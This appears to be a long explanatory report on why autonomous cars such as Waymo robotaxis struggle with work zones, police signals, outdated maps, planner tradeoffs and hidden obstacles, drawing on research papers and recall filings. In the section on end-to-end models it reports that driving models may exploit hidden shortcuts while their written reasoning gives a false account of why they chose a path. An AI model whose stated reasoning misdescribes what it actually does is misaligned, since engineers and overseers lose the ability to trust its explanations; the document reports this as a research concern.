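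A detector that Ghosh and colleagues trained on labels from one city did worse in the other cities than one trained on all of them, and methods designed to close such gaps barely helped. On a more lenient version of AP, the shortfall was 5.4 points for cones, 13.8 for barricades and 20.7 for vertical panels. A robotaxi company that moves into a new city may therefore have to collect and label examples there, even though the federal manual covers both the old city and the new one.

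Nearly all the ROADWork images show daylight and fair weather, so the results say little about a lane that a crew closes at night.

The shortage of examples has eased since 2024. Work zones make up a large share of *nuReasoning* (2026), a set of 20,000 clips of rare driving situations. An automatic screen scored each candidate clip's difficulty from the footage, and human experts checked those that passed. About 81% of the final clips are in the lowest accepted difficulty band, where the car must clearly adjust its driving but faces no immediate near-conflict. Only 0.4% are in the highest. More data of this kind should help more with ordinary closures than with the odd layouts that cause trouble.

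Finding work zones in stored images is also different from recognising them on the road. To search other datasets, Ghosh and colleagues counted an image as a work zone if it had at least three work-zone objects of at least two kinds, covering at least 10% of the picture. With their trained detector, this rule found 411 work zones in one large dataset, compared with 32 using an existing detector, and 85% of its finds were correct. The rule would be useless as a warning, because a cone at 100 metres covers less than a hundredth of 1% of a full frame. It would also miss a ramp that a crew had closed with a single sign, and Waymo's cars drove past roughly that kind of closure in Phoenix.

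### From objects to a path

By 2026 researchers were putting more of the blame on inference. *WorkDrive* argues that current vision-language models detect cones and barriers but base their reasoning on objects that were common in their training, such as traffic lights and pedestrians. Its remedy is the written explanations described earlier. To produce them, separate vision programs first list the objects in each training scene and mark which ones lie along the car's path. A language model must then use this list when it explains the driver's choice, so it cannot ignore the cones.

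Training on these explanations cut the average displacement error, the mean distance between the predicted path and the human driver's, by 9.0%. A further round of training, which rewarded the model only for drawing a path that matched the manoeuvre it had just named, cut the error by another 3.0%. About 88% of the original error remained. Some of that is harmless, since two good drivers rarely take exactly the same path, but the gain would probably have been larger if missing explanations were the main obstacle.

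The second round of training should have had no effect on a model whose paths already matched its words, so the effect it did have suggests a mismatch. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured this kind of mismatch directly. They trained a vision-language model to state which side of the road the work occupied before it drew a path, and tested it on 2,306 ROADWork scenes. When the model named a side, it was right 92.7% of the time. However, 2.25% of its paths ended on the side it had said to avoid.

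SAGE therefore gives the model less control over the path:

1. A separate program proposes 120 possible paths from the road surface and the positions of the cones and barriers.
2. A second program ranks the paths by their geometry.
3. The vision-language model states the lane's status and the hazardous side, then draws its own path. SAGE moves proposals that resemble this path up the ranking.
4. A final check, based on the federal manual, looks for a path that enters closed space, crosses a row of cones or ends on the hazardous side. If it finds one, it tries to substitute a similar path that passes.

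In 87% of the scenes, at least one proposed path was within 10 pixels of the human's path on average, but the geometric ranking often selected a different one. Poor selection among the available paths accounted for 53% of its error. Adding the model's assessment and the final check reduced the average error by 8.3% and rule violations by 37%.

Nearly two-thirds of the violations therefore remained. The check relies on the model's own statement of which side is hazardous, which is wrong about 1 time in 14. Such an error could make the check approve a path into the closed lane without flagging a problem. When the check finds a violation but no acceptable substitute, SAGE keeps the original path and records the violation as unresolved. On the road, that record could be used to trigger slowing down or asking for help. However, SAGE predicts only the shape of the path, not speed or timing.

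*Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* identifies eight patterns of failure. Its patching system, REACT-Drive, uses rules and planning code based on these patterns, which engineers can inspect, but it may not correct a failure unlike any of the eight.

Ghosh and colleagues' earlier path predictor, which doesn't use a language model, placed 75.3% of its predictions within half a degree of the human's with ROADWork's object labels, up from 67.2% with labels from an ordinary city dataset. At 100 metres, half a degree is almost 0.9 metres, enough to put a car's wheels across a row of cones. The predictor sometimes simply predicted a path towards the vehicle in front, and it failed in heavily blocked zones. In one sequence it drew a path through work-zone objects and corrected the path only when the car was closer.

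### How researchers score the models

Waymo has released its own test material, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which contains 4,021 short segments of difficult driving from the company's logs. An automatic search of a sample of 6.4 million miles picked out 6,888 miles as candidates, and human reviewers kept about 30% of what it found. Construction is one of 11 categories and covers damaged surfaces, detours around closures, and people in uniform directing traffic.

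Expert raters scored three possible paths in each scene from 0 to 10. A model gets the score of the rated path that its prediction most resembles, reduced if the prediction strays too far from that path, but never below 4. The leading entries that Xu and colleagues describe scored between about 7.5 and 8.0. These averages cover all 11 categories, so we can't tell from them whether a model handles construction better or worse than other categories, such as cyclists.

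The scoring is also too loose for closures. Five seconds ahead, at about 25 mph or more, a prediction can be 1.8 metres to one side of a rated path and still get that path's full score. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 12-foot lane has only about 0.8 metres to spare on each side. A predicted path could put the car about a metre over the row of cones at that point without lowering the score, so a high score is weak evidence that a model will keep the car out of a closed lane.

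Displacement error, the measure used in the ROADWork studies, has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues compared 19 entries and found only a mild link between a small average displacement error and a good score from human raters. One entry had one of the smallest errors but a much worse rating than most. An 8 or 9% reduction in displacement error is encouraging, but SAGE's count of rule violations is a better guide to the danger to road workers.

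All these scores also come from recorded scenes. The model produces a path and researchers compare it with what people did or preferred, but no car follows it. A real car would see the closure many more times as it approached, and might correct an early mistake. A small steering error could also make matters worse, because it changes everything the cameras record afterwards.

### People who direct traffic

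A flagger or police officer can override signs, signals and cones. To obey, a driver has to judge whether the person has authority, what the gesture means, who it is meant for, and how long the order lasts.

Clothing can suggest that someone has authority to direct traffic, but it doesn't settle the matter. A worker in a bright vest may be waving to a colleague, and a passer-by without one may direct traffic sensibly after a crash until the police arrive. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a robotaxi should do if someone who is not an officer waves it through a red light. A reasonable answer is that it should need much better evidence to follow a stranger's signal to go than to follow a signal to stop. A car loses little by stopping on a city street, and the stranger may know of a danger that its sensors have missed. The drawback is that anyone can then hold up a robotaxi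 by raising a hand.

The meaning of a gesture depends on where the person is facing. An officer can stop one street with a raised palm while waving another through with the other arm. A STOP/SLOW paddle is easier to interpret, but the driver still has to keep watching it. In one ROADWork sequence, a worker shows STOP while a truck comes through and then turns the paddle to SLOW, so even a correct reading of the first image would be out of date a few seconds later.

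Public datasets offer little help with people's signals. ROADWork, which *WorkDrive* describes as the largest public work-zone dataset, marks workers and police officers, but Ghosh and colleagues treated gestures as out of scope. Waymo's dataset includes people directing traffic but has no separate score for how well models obey them.

The published models also have almost no memory of earlier commands. SAGE works from a single image and the path so far. The model in *WorkDrive* uses three images that span 0.8 seconds. Waymo's research baseline uses the camera views from one moment and a few seconds of the car's own motion. If a 12-metre truck crosses in front of an officer at 5 metres per second, it can hide the officer for more than 2 seconds, and by then none of these models would have an image of the command. Commercial systems usually track people and vehicles for longer than this, but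 a system can keep track of a hidden officer without continuing to follow the officer's last instruction.

### The collision of 8 May 2026

Recall 26E087, the second of two that Waymo filed on 19 November, concerns this situation. The fullest account is AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an enthusiast website's summary of the filing. On 8 May, one of the officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo robotaxi to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

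Waymo's statement, as The Straits Times reported it, confirms that the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer. AutoSpies concludes that the car in effect forgot the order. That is the most natural reading, but other faults, each needing a different repair, could cause the same behaviour. The software might have recorded the order and let it lapse after a set time, or let the apparently clear intersection outweigh it.

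Waymo's school bus recall shows that a car can stop obeying a signal to stop while still recognising the vehicle that gave it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that cars which had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus moved off before the bus had turned off its red lights or retracted its stop arm. It added that it had designed the software to avoid delaying priority vehicles, including school buses. If that feature made the cars move, as the filing seems to imply, the goal of not delaying the bus overrode the bus's signal to stop, which was still in force.

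In both cases the car stopped correctly and then started too soon. The obvious remedy is to have the car obey a stop order until someone with authority ends it, by waving the car on, turning the paddle or leaving the intersection to its traffic lights. A clear road would not be enough to end the order, because an officer often stops a car for something its driver can't see, as on 8 May, when the danger was behind the obstruction.

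Such a rule would sometimes leave a car stranded, because officers walk away without releasing every driver, and a truck may park where it permanently hides them. The car therefore needs a time limit after which it treats the order as expired. That limit should be generous, since leaving too early can cause a crash, while waiting a little too long usually causes only delay. A long wait is also a good time to consult a remote assistant. On 8 May, though, the software's readings showed a clear way ahead, so it would have had to treat its blocked view as a reason to ask.

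Waymo began sending out the update in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and finished on 6 November, 26 weeks after the collision. Neither account gives the number of times a car has ignored an officer without hitting anything. The freeway restrictions don't address this problem, since officers mostly direct traffic by hand on city streets.

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On 6 November, the day Waymo completed that update, one of its driverless cars met a closure without cones. California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers were running a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280 near San Francisco. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars weave slowly across the lanes with their lights on, so that nobody can overtake and the road ahead empties. The officers were clearing debris, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, which draws on an NBC Bay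 Area report. The CHP confirmed that several officers used their vehicles to stop the Waymo from passing, after which it stayed back with the other traffic.

Accounts of how the car behaved differ. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, says it edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated before a cruiser swerved into the gap. Rivers adds that it drove briefly on the shoulder. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* says it tried to speed past in the left lane, and that the break was for a construction vehicle and workers on the road, not debris.

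Part of the difference may come from the footage. A passenger in another car filmed the encounter, and the video had more than 3.3 million views within days. Richman reports in *San Francisco Waymo Tries to Pass CHP Cars Holding Back Freeway Traffic* that a copy on Reddit was labelled as sped up, and that one commenter wondered whether this made the car look worse. Richman reports no sign that anyone altered the original. Sped-up footage could make a hesitant car look reckless, but the CHP confirmed that the car did try to pass.

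The attempt is serious because, during a traffic break, people may be standing on the road ahead, believing that no traffic can reach them. Unlike a crew behind a taper, they may have no signs, cones or buffer space to protect them, only the patrol cars holding traffic back.

Hogan recalls not knowing what a traffic break was when he first encountered one in California. He slowed down and stayed behind the police anyway, because an officer swerving across the road with lights flashing plainly didn't want to be overtaken. He concludes that driving is social as well as rule-based, and that the social side was always going to be the hard part for robotaxis. The example partly supports him. He didn't need to have seen the manoeuvre before or know its name, but he did need to recognise that the police were swerving on purpose.

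A programmer could write a rule for this case: do not overtake a patrol car that is weaving across the lanes with its lights on. The rule can't cover every patrol car with flashing lights, because drivers often have to pass one parked on the shoulder or beside a crash. The software would have to recognise a weaving car from its movement early enough to stay behind it. It would also need rules for a single motorcycle officer, a highway truck doing the same job, or a traffic break that has just begun in the next lane.

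On Interstate 280, officers on the road corrected the car by driving into its path, and no human fallback is known to have helped. The CHP said it had not been in touch with Waymo about the incident. Potter adds that the officers did not coordinate with the car's remote operators, and no published account reports that a remote operator stepped in.

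## When the stored map and the planner lead a car into a closure

Software that detects every cone can still send a car into a closed lane. It has to weigh the cones against a stored map that may show the lane as open, and then weigh the closure against other dangers on the road.

### What the stored map does on an ordinary day

Researchers usually call the stored map a high-definition (HD) map. It is far more detailed than a phone's navigation map, recording traffic rules and locating lane edges and crosswalks to within centimetres. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) describes how a planner can treat the mapped lanes as legal rails to drive along, plan beyond the range of the sensors, and apply local traffic law.

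The car also uses the map to locate itself, by finding the position where its sensor data best fit the map. *Robust Localization for Autonomous Vehicles in Highway Scenes* (2026), a study of autonomous trucks on Texas interstates, says a truck needs to know its sideways position to within 20 centimetres and its heading to within 0.3°. With a heading error of 1°, an object 100 metres ahead would appear 1.7 metres, or nearly half a lane, to one side of its true position, and the software could assign a cone to the wrong lane.

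Road works make the map less reliable for locating the car as well as for showing the lanes. The Texas study lists construction among three main challenges for positioning on highways, because it can quickly create large mismatches between the map and the sensor data. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the problem by having the software discard parts of the map that no longer matched the road, and the average sideways error fell from 16.3 to 12.5 centimetres.

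### How often the road and the map disagree

Lambert and Hays used five months of fleet data from the self-driving company Argo AI to estimate how often permanent changes occur. They divided the maps of six American cities into 30-metre squares. During that time, lanes or crosswalks changed in about 7 of every 1,000 squares in Pittsburgh and fewer than 1 in 1,000 in Palo Alto. The estimate covers city streets but not highways.

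Temporary changes are much more common. Waymo said in the spring that its vehicles navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. For a fleet of about 3,800 cars, that is two or three zones per car each day. The figure doesn't separate closed freeway lanes from smaller works such as a trench beside a city street, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate from the 24 freeway entries. But robotaxis have to cope with temporary layouts every day, and no company can resurvey every street each time a crew puts out cones.

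### Software that checks the map

Map-change detection software compares sensor data with the map and reports when they no longer match. Lambert and Hays assembled the first public dataset of real changes for this task. It contains 1,043 recordings averaging about 54 seconds, and more than 200 include a real change. Real changes were too rare to train on, so the researchers made artificial ones by altering correct maps, for example by deleting a crosswalk.

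Their best model averaged 84% accuracy on artificial changes but only 73% on real ones, where guessing would score 50%. It caught 72% of the real changes and raised false alarms at 26% of the unchanged places.

That false alarm rate is far too high for a moving car. Lambert and Hays put the chance that a car is at a changed place at any given moment at about 1 in 18,000. With the model's error rates, only about 1 alarm in 6,500 would be genuine. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more real changes. The researchers concluded that such a model was still far from accurate enough to use on a vehicle.

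Later results are not much better. Du and colleagues tested their system on added and deleted crosswalks in the same dataset. It caught 48.9% of the changes, compared with 40.0% for the older method, and average accuracy rose from 54.1% to 57.4%. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 73% because the test covered only crosswalks. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still describes reliably detecting every local change as an open problem.

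Part of the difficulty is the training data. According to *M3TR* (2024), most artificial map changes are not logically consistent with the sensor data. If a researcher shifts a lane on the map, the curb in the camera image stays where it was, and a model may learn to detect the edit rather than real changes to the road. Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) released *ArgoTweak*, which they describe as the first dataset to combine a realistic old map, the current map and the sensor data.

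Even a perfect detector of this kind might miss a lane that a crew has closed for one night, because the cones often stand on a road whose paint still matches the map exactly. Lambert and Hays deliberately left cones, barriers and temporary closures to the car's object detection, so their results have little bearing on the situation in which Waymo's cars failed.

Sharing maps between cars can even erase temporary closures. Du and colleagues' system merges what several cars record on successive trips, which gradually removes anything temporary from the map. This is useful for removing a parked truck, but it could also remove a lane-closure taper set up last night. The researchers leave distinguishing permanent changes from passing obstructions to future work.

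### Drawing the map while driving

In online mapping, software draws the lanes from sensor data as the car moves. This avoids relying on an outdated map, but the software can't draw lanes hidden behind a truck, so many systems also use a stored map.

A system that combines sensor data with a stored map can repeat the map's mistakes. *NavMapFusion* (2025), which uses an ordinary navigation map, sometimes left out parts of the road that were visible to the sensors but missing from the map. When more than 70% of the map's lines were missing, it did worse than with no map. Randomly deleting 10% of the lines during training made it more robust, because this trained the model not to depend on a complete map. *Uni-PrevPredMap* (Peng, 2025) similarly trains one model both with and without a stored map.

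These methods make the software less dependent on the map, but they mostly produce better lane lines, and a coned-off lane may still have clear lines. Other traffic can help show that a lane is closed. *What-If Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020) suggests trusting a mapped lane less the more often vehicles depart from it. If thirty cars in a row leave the right lane at the same point, the lane is probably closed, even if the software hasn't recognised any cones. But at three in the morning there may be no traffic to learn from, and a robotaxi could wrongly treat a closed lane as open because another robotaxi has just made the same mistake.

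### How much three cones should change the odds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine the map with new evidence. Suppose that a lane the map shows as open is in fact closed once for every 1,000 times it is open. The prior odds of a closure are then 1 to 1,000. Suppose also that the software is ten times as likely to detect a cone if the lane is closed as if it is open, so each cone multiplies the odds by 10. After three cones, the odds are:

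1/1,000 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1

With three cones, the probability is 50%. It would have been 9% with two and would be 91% with four.

This calculation wrongly treats the cones as independent evidence. Crews put out cones in rows, even beside lanes that stay open. Suppose a car that has passed one cone finds another nearby 95% of the time if the lane is closed and 80% of the time if it is open. The second and third cones then each multiply the odds of a closure by 95/80, or about 1.2. Three cones bring the odds to about 14 to 1,000, a probability of 1.4% instead of 50%.

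If low sun hides one cone from the camera, it probably hides the next few as well. Software that treats each undetected cone as independent evidence will overestimate the probability that the lane is open.

Judging the row as a whole is better. If a slanting row of three cones were 2,000 times as likely in a closed lane as in an open one, seeing it would raise the odds that the lane is closed from 1:1,000 to 2:1, a probability of about 67%.

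The result also depends heavily on the prior. Lambert and Hays warn that software that uses the map as a "hard prior" may make confident but incorrect assumptions. At the extreme, the software gives a closure a prior probability of zero, and no number of cones can raise it, because zero times anything is zero. But if a road agency's schedule shows that a crew may be working on this stretch tonight, the prior odds might be 1 to 1, and a single cone would raise the probability to 91%. Waymo's June changes to how it identifies pre-planned construction zones could therefore help even if its cars became no better at recognising cones.

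### The planner as a comparison of costs

The planner still has to choose a path when there is a 50% chance that a lane is closed. A common method is to assign a penalty to each bad outcome on a path, multiply it by the outcome's probability, and choose the path with the lowest total.

Suppose a truck is drifting towards a car on a freeway, and the car could escape into the next lane, which may be closed. Entering that lane carries a penalty of 50 if it is closed and none if it is open. Staying in its current lane carries a 2% chance of a collision, which has a penalty of 1,000, so the expected penalty for staying is 20.

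| Belief that the lane is closed | Cost of entering a closed lane | Estimated chance of collision if the car stays | Expected cost of entering | Expected cost of staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 2% | 10 | 20 | Enter |
| 50% | 50 | 2% | 25 | 20 | Stay |
| 100% | 15 | 2% | 15 | 20 | Enter |
| 100% | 50 | 6% | 50 | 60 | Enter |

These numbers are an illustration and don't come from Waymo's code.

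A car that enters a closed lane after estimating a 20% chance of closure has failed to detect the closure, and better detection could correct the mistake. If the developer sets the penalty for entering a closed lane at only 15, the car enters even when it estimates a 100% chance of closure, so more training on cones would not help. The car makes the same error if the penalty is reasonable but the software overestimates the danger from the truck, at 6% instead of 2%.

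In its June filing with NHTSA, Waymo left open whether its cars had failed to recognize closures or had given them the wrong priority. The two can be hard to separate. For example, if a car is 35% sure that a road is closed and its planner sets the penalty for entering a closure at 50, the expected penalty is 17.5. If the threshold for staying out is 20, the car will enter. Raising either the car's belief to 45% or the penalty to 60 would have kept it out, so an engineer could reasonably blame either number.

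Another Waymo recall gives a clearer example of a poor decision after detection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slowed down but did not always stop. Fox Business reports that in the incident that led to the recall, an empty car slowed but kept going on a road with a 40 mph limit. Recognition may still have played a part, since the software might have judged the flood probably passable.

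Setting an extremely high penalty for a closed lane could make the car overreact to weak evidence of a closure. At a penalty of 10,000, a 0.2% chance of closure would be enough to offset the danger from the truck. A stray cone beside an open lane could then keep the car next to a truck that is drifting into it. The example leaves out braking, which would often be the best choice. Slowing down early gives the car time to collect evidence and makes either mistake less harmful. This is a good reason for Waymo's June software to reduce speed when a car detects only that it may be in a construction zone.

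### When the works require the car to break a rule

A planner can also keep too strictly to its usual path. Crews often direct drivers to cross a solid line, use the shoulder or drive in what is normally the opposing lane. If the planner allows no exceptions to the permanent rules, the car will stop at the cones and wait, possibly in the only lane still open.

Suppose that crossing the line does 100 units of harm if the rule is still in force and none if the works have suspended it, and that waiting does 10. By the same arithmetic, the car should cross only when it estimates a probability above 90% that the works have suspended the rule. A car that underestimates this probability blocks the road, while one that overestimates it may meet oncoming traffic.

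A Waymo car drove into opposing lanes in a Phoenix work zone on 19 June 2024. The Independent's *Nobody’s home* describes body camera footage in which a police officer walks up to the car, finds no driver and explains the problem to a customer support employee. According to Jalopnik's *Self-Driving Taxi Drives Into Oncoming Traffic, Takes Off From Cop*, the officer told a passer-by that the car had been going east in the westbound lanes and that it "takes off in the intersection" when he put his lights on. The car also ran a red light and "freaked out", according to dispatch records cited by Police1.

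Waymo blamed inconsistent construction signs for sending the car into the wrong lane, and said something then blocked it from returning for about 30 seconds. The signs may well have been confusing, since crews make mistakes. But a car should enter an opposing lane only when its software has high confidence in the move, and inconsistent signs are a reason to lower that confidence. If the car's map correctly showed which way traffic runs in those lanes, as it presumably did, the software gave the map too little weight or misjudged which lane the car was in. Programming a car to rely less on its map whenever it detects road works would therefore be a poor remedy, because the map may be wrong about which lanes are open but still right about the direction of oncoming traffic.

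Waymo has also had reasons outside work zones to make its cars less rigid. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reported that the cars had begun to bend traffic laws and drive less patiently, citing an illegal U-turn that San Bruno police saw. Cars need some flexibility where roadworks override the permanent rules, but a planner that penalizes all rule-breaking less would also be more likely to cross a line of cones. Linking the behaviour the Journal reported to the later freeway entries would be speculation.

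### Whether end-to-end models remove these failures

Some developers prefer to train a model on driving instead of setting costs by hand. *SSP* (2026) traces this approach from early networks, which turned sensor data directly into steering and braking, to vision-language-action models, which connect written reasoning about a scene with the car's path.

The argument for this approach is strongest where rules conflict. No engineer can list every combination of solid line, shoulder, cone and truck and assign each a sensible penalty, but a model can learn from human drivers, who resolve these conflicts all the time. A single network can also keep information that a list of objects leaves out. For example, a crew's half-finished row of cones may suggest that the lane is about to close, but that clue could be lost if the detection software reports only "four cones".

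Recent results also suggest that developers can train models to avoid some failures. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gave existing models further training in a closed loop, where the model's own choices determine what happens next. In tests that required the car to clear a conflict point safely, one model's success rate rose from 15% to 86% after two rounds of training, and another's rose from 60% to 79%. These tests don't show how the models would handle a closed lane.

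In the same study, the second model's safe passages fell from 60% to 23% after open-loop training, in which a model's output has no effect on what happens next. The model made slightly more progress than before in the paired control scenarios, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have thought the training had helped.

*SteerVLA* (2026) found that its model recovered poorly after a wrong action, such as an early or aggressive lane change, had put the car in an unfamiliar position. This is probably because the training data came mostly from expert drivers. Experts seldom drive into closed lanes by mistake, so the data contains few examples of how to get out of one.

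Critics also doubt that a model's written reasoning reveals why it chose a path. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, end-to-end models can exploit shortcuts that average scores do not reveal, and language explanations may conceal the real mechanism. In a work zone, a model could plausibly learn to follow the vehicle in front. This works at most closures, because that vehicle usually merges, but it fails when there is no vehicle to follow. Even when the model is following another vehicle, it might write that it is merging because of the cones. The path planner SAGE, described earlier, showed a milder mismatch when its language model sometimes drew paths towards the side it had just called hazardous.

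*BLUE* (2026) adds a small gate that turns a model's language output on or off, and trains the gate on whether the language led to better driving. This is a sensible standard for performance, but language that improves the driving can still describe it falsely.

An end-to-end model still has to weigh a possible closure against other hazards, but engineers don't set those priorities and can't easily read them. This makes it even harder to tell whether the car failed to recognize the closure or recognized it and gave it the wrong priority.

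Engineers can investigate such a model, or a system with separate steps, by changing the scene. They could digitally remove the cones from a recording of a car entering a closure and run the software again. If the path stays the same, the cones probably didn't influence it. They could then restore the cones and remove the drifting truck. If the car stays out of the closed lane, the software had taken account of the closure but given more weight to the truck. The review calls for more evaluation of this kind. The edited scenes have to look realistic, since a model might react to a badly erased cone instead of to its absence, and each test shows only how the software behaves in that scene.

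## Dense obstacles, hidden space and surfaces that cannot be driven

An ADS can fail on a street even when every lane is open. It has to work out which objects around it are solid, which may move, what is behind them, and whether the ground ahead will bear the car's weight. Building sites make all of this harder because they fill a short stretch of road with machines, fences, people and holes.

### Objects that merge or split

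A lidar records separate points, and software has to group them into objects. The simplest method puts any two points closer than a set distance into the same object. If the limit is 50 centimetres, the software groups a worker standing 40 centimetres from a parked van with the van. The ADS then predicts that the whole shape will stay still, and it may not register a pedestrian until the worker has stepped away.

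A limit of 20 centimetres would separate the two but break up distant objects. The lidar in the earlier cone example has rows of beams 0.2° apart. Beyond about 57 metres, those rows are more than 20 centimetres apart, so one van could become a stack of thin strips. Splitting can also make a parked truck appear to move. If the software matches one piece of the truck with a different piece a metre further along, a tenth of a second later, it will calculate a speed of 10 metres per second (22 mph).

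Developers can reduce these errors by training a network to group the points, because the network learns the usual shapes of vans and people. But clutter produces the shapes that appear least often in the network's training data, such as a worker leaning into an excavator or pipes stacked against a fence.

It is unclear how often this causes crashes. Waymo did not name merging or splitting as a cause in its recall filings on poles, gates and floodwater, but that is only weak evidence that the problem is rare, because it left the cause box blank on all three forms.

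### Poles, chains and gates

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over. It was travelling at 8 mph, according to a crash report to NHTSA, and nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software and map on 672 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company said such a collision could occur when four things were true together:

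- the pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface
- the perception software gave the pole a "low damage score"
- the pole was in the car's intended path, for instance during a pullover
- there was nothing else near the pole that the car would avoid

Waymo did not define the damage score, which was badly wrong for a utility pole. The score presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do, which would help a car drive through a floating plastic bag without braking.

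*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a commentary on the filing, suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. It also questions how a low score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. The last of Waymo's four conditions may partly explain this. If a fence or a bin stood beside a pole, the car would have steered round both, and a tester would have seen it avoid the pole. Many successful passes could therefore have hidden the fault. The four conditions are also more likely to occur together than they appear, since an alley with poles inside its edges and little else nearby meets most of them.

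Waymo corrected both the software and the map within 16 days. The map correction adds a hard edge beside permanent poles, but the car would depend entirely on the software to avoid a scaffolding pole that a crew put up that morning.

Chains are harder to detect than poles. At 50 metres, a level chain 2 centimetres thick would be about one pixel thick in the example camera. The rows of the example lidar's beams are about 17 centimetres apart at that distance, so the chain has roughly a 1 in 9 chance of being hit by one. The other beams pass above or below the chain and land on the road behind it, which is normally good evidence that the way is clear. A gate made of widely spaced bars causes the same problem.

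Waymo cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers at least 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven collisions that the agency had asked about and nine more that Waymo disclosed. Waymo had installed improved software on all 1,212 recalled vehicles by 26 December 2024, four months before it decided to file the recall. It said the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions, but gave no figure. The last collision happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and Waymo did not say which version that car was running.

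The company attributed the collisions to how the car detected the barrier or how it responded, the same two possibilities it left open in its freeway recall. If the software registered two posts but not the chain between them, it would also have split one barrier into separate objects.

A person in the driver's seat may not prevent such a collision. In August 2024, a Waymo car in Atlanta hit a fallen utility line at 23 mph with a test driver on board, according to another crash report to NHTSA. The ADS was still driving when the car hit the line, so the test driver had not taken over.

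### False alarms and misses

Detection software usually gives each possible object a confidence score, and the developer chooses the minimum score at which the car reacts. Lowering that threshold helps the car detect more chains, but also makes it brake for steam from a manhole or litter in the wind, since both can reflect laser pulses.

Imagine a fleet that drives a million miles and meets 100 chains. The figures here are invented:

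| Threshold | Chains hit | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 50 times |
| Low | 1 | 5,000 times |

The lower threshold prevents nine collisions and adds 4,950 false alarms, or 550 for each collision prevented. If more than 1 in 550 of those false alarms leads to a rear-end crash, the lower threshold causes more crashes than it prevents. A slow collision with a chain may only scratch the car, while a rear-end crash can injure people in two vehicles.

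A second sensor can improve this tradeoff. Radar passes through steam, so the software can discount a cloud that appears on lidar but not on radar. But wood also reflects radar weakly, so software that ignores everything radar misses could ignore a wooden pole.

Slowing down helps when a car is unsure about a closure. It also helps with a chain, which is easier to detect at close range, but it helps much less with water, whose depth may remain uncertain until the car is in it.

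### People hidden behind vehicles

A car cannot detect a person completely hidden behind a van, whatever its detection threshold, so it can only drive as though someone might be there.

If a pedestrian walks out at 1.5 metres per second from between two parked vans, 1 metre from the path of a car travelling at 20 mph, they reach that path in two-thirds of a second. If the ADS takes half a second to react and then brakes hard, at 6 m/s², the car will still be doing about 18 mph when it hits the pedestrian in the worst case. With 2 metres of clearance, the pedestrian takes twice as long, and the car has time to slow to about 9 mph.

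A narrow street lacks that extra metre. With only 1 metre of clearance, the car would have to travel at about 2 mph to be sure of stopping before the pedestrian reached its path. Human drivers rarely go that slowly past parked vans. They accept a small risk at each one and look for clues such as feet under a vehicle or a ball rolling into the road.

Vehicles can emerge from hidden space as well, as one did in the collision of 8 May 2026 described earlier.

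Waymo's overall record with pedestrians appears good. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to the company's own data from 170 million driverless miles, its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. That figure combines pedestrians in plain view with those who step out from behind something, and most of the miles probably involved neither a building site nor a row of vans.

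### The freezing robot problem

In a complex enough scene, a planner that allows for every hidden person and every possible movement may find no safe path, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the "freezing robot" problem. The paper studied robots among pedestrians, but an autonomous car on a crowded street faces a similar problem.

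Two people, with a 2-metre gap between them, are walking side by side towards a robot 0.8 metres wide. The planner predicts each person's path separately and allows for each to drift sideways by up to 0.3 metres per second. That drift could narrow the gap to 1.4 metres after one second, 0.8 metres after two and 0.2 metres after three. If the robot will meet them in three seconds, the planner rules out passing between them. When walls or other people block the way round, the robot stops, even though both pedestrians would probably have walked straight past it.

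Better prediction would help but would not remove the problem. If the two people were walking shoulder to shoulder, half a metre apart, the robot could not fit between them even if it predicted their paths perfectly. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows that freezing persists even when the planner is given everyone's path in advance, because each extra person fills more of a fixed area until no free path remains. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) accepts this argument and concludes that a robot needs a model of how people and robots cooperate to avoid each other.

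People get through crowds because they make room for one another. Trautman's planner therefore predicts all the paths jointly, including the robot's own. It multiplies the separate predictions together and then multiplies the result by a factor for each pair of people, or person and robot, that come within a distance d of each other:

1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model penalizes close encounters, and h sets the distance that counts as close. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 for two bodies in the same place and nearly 1 for two that are far apart.

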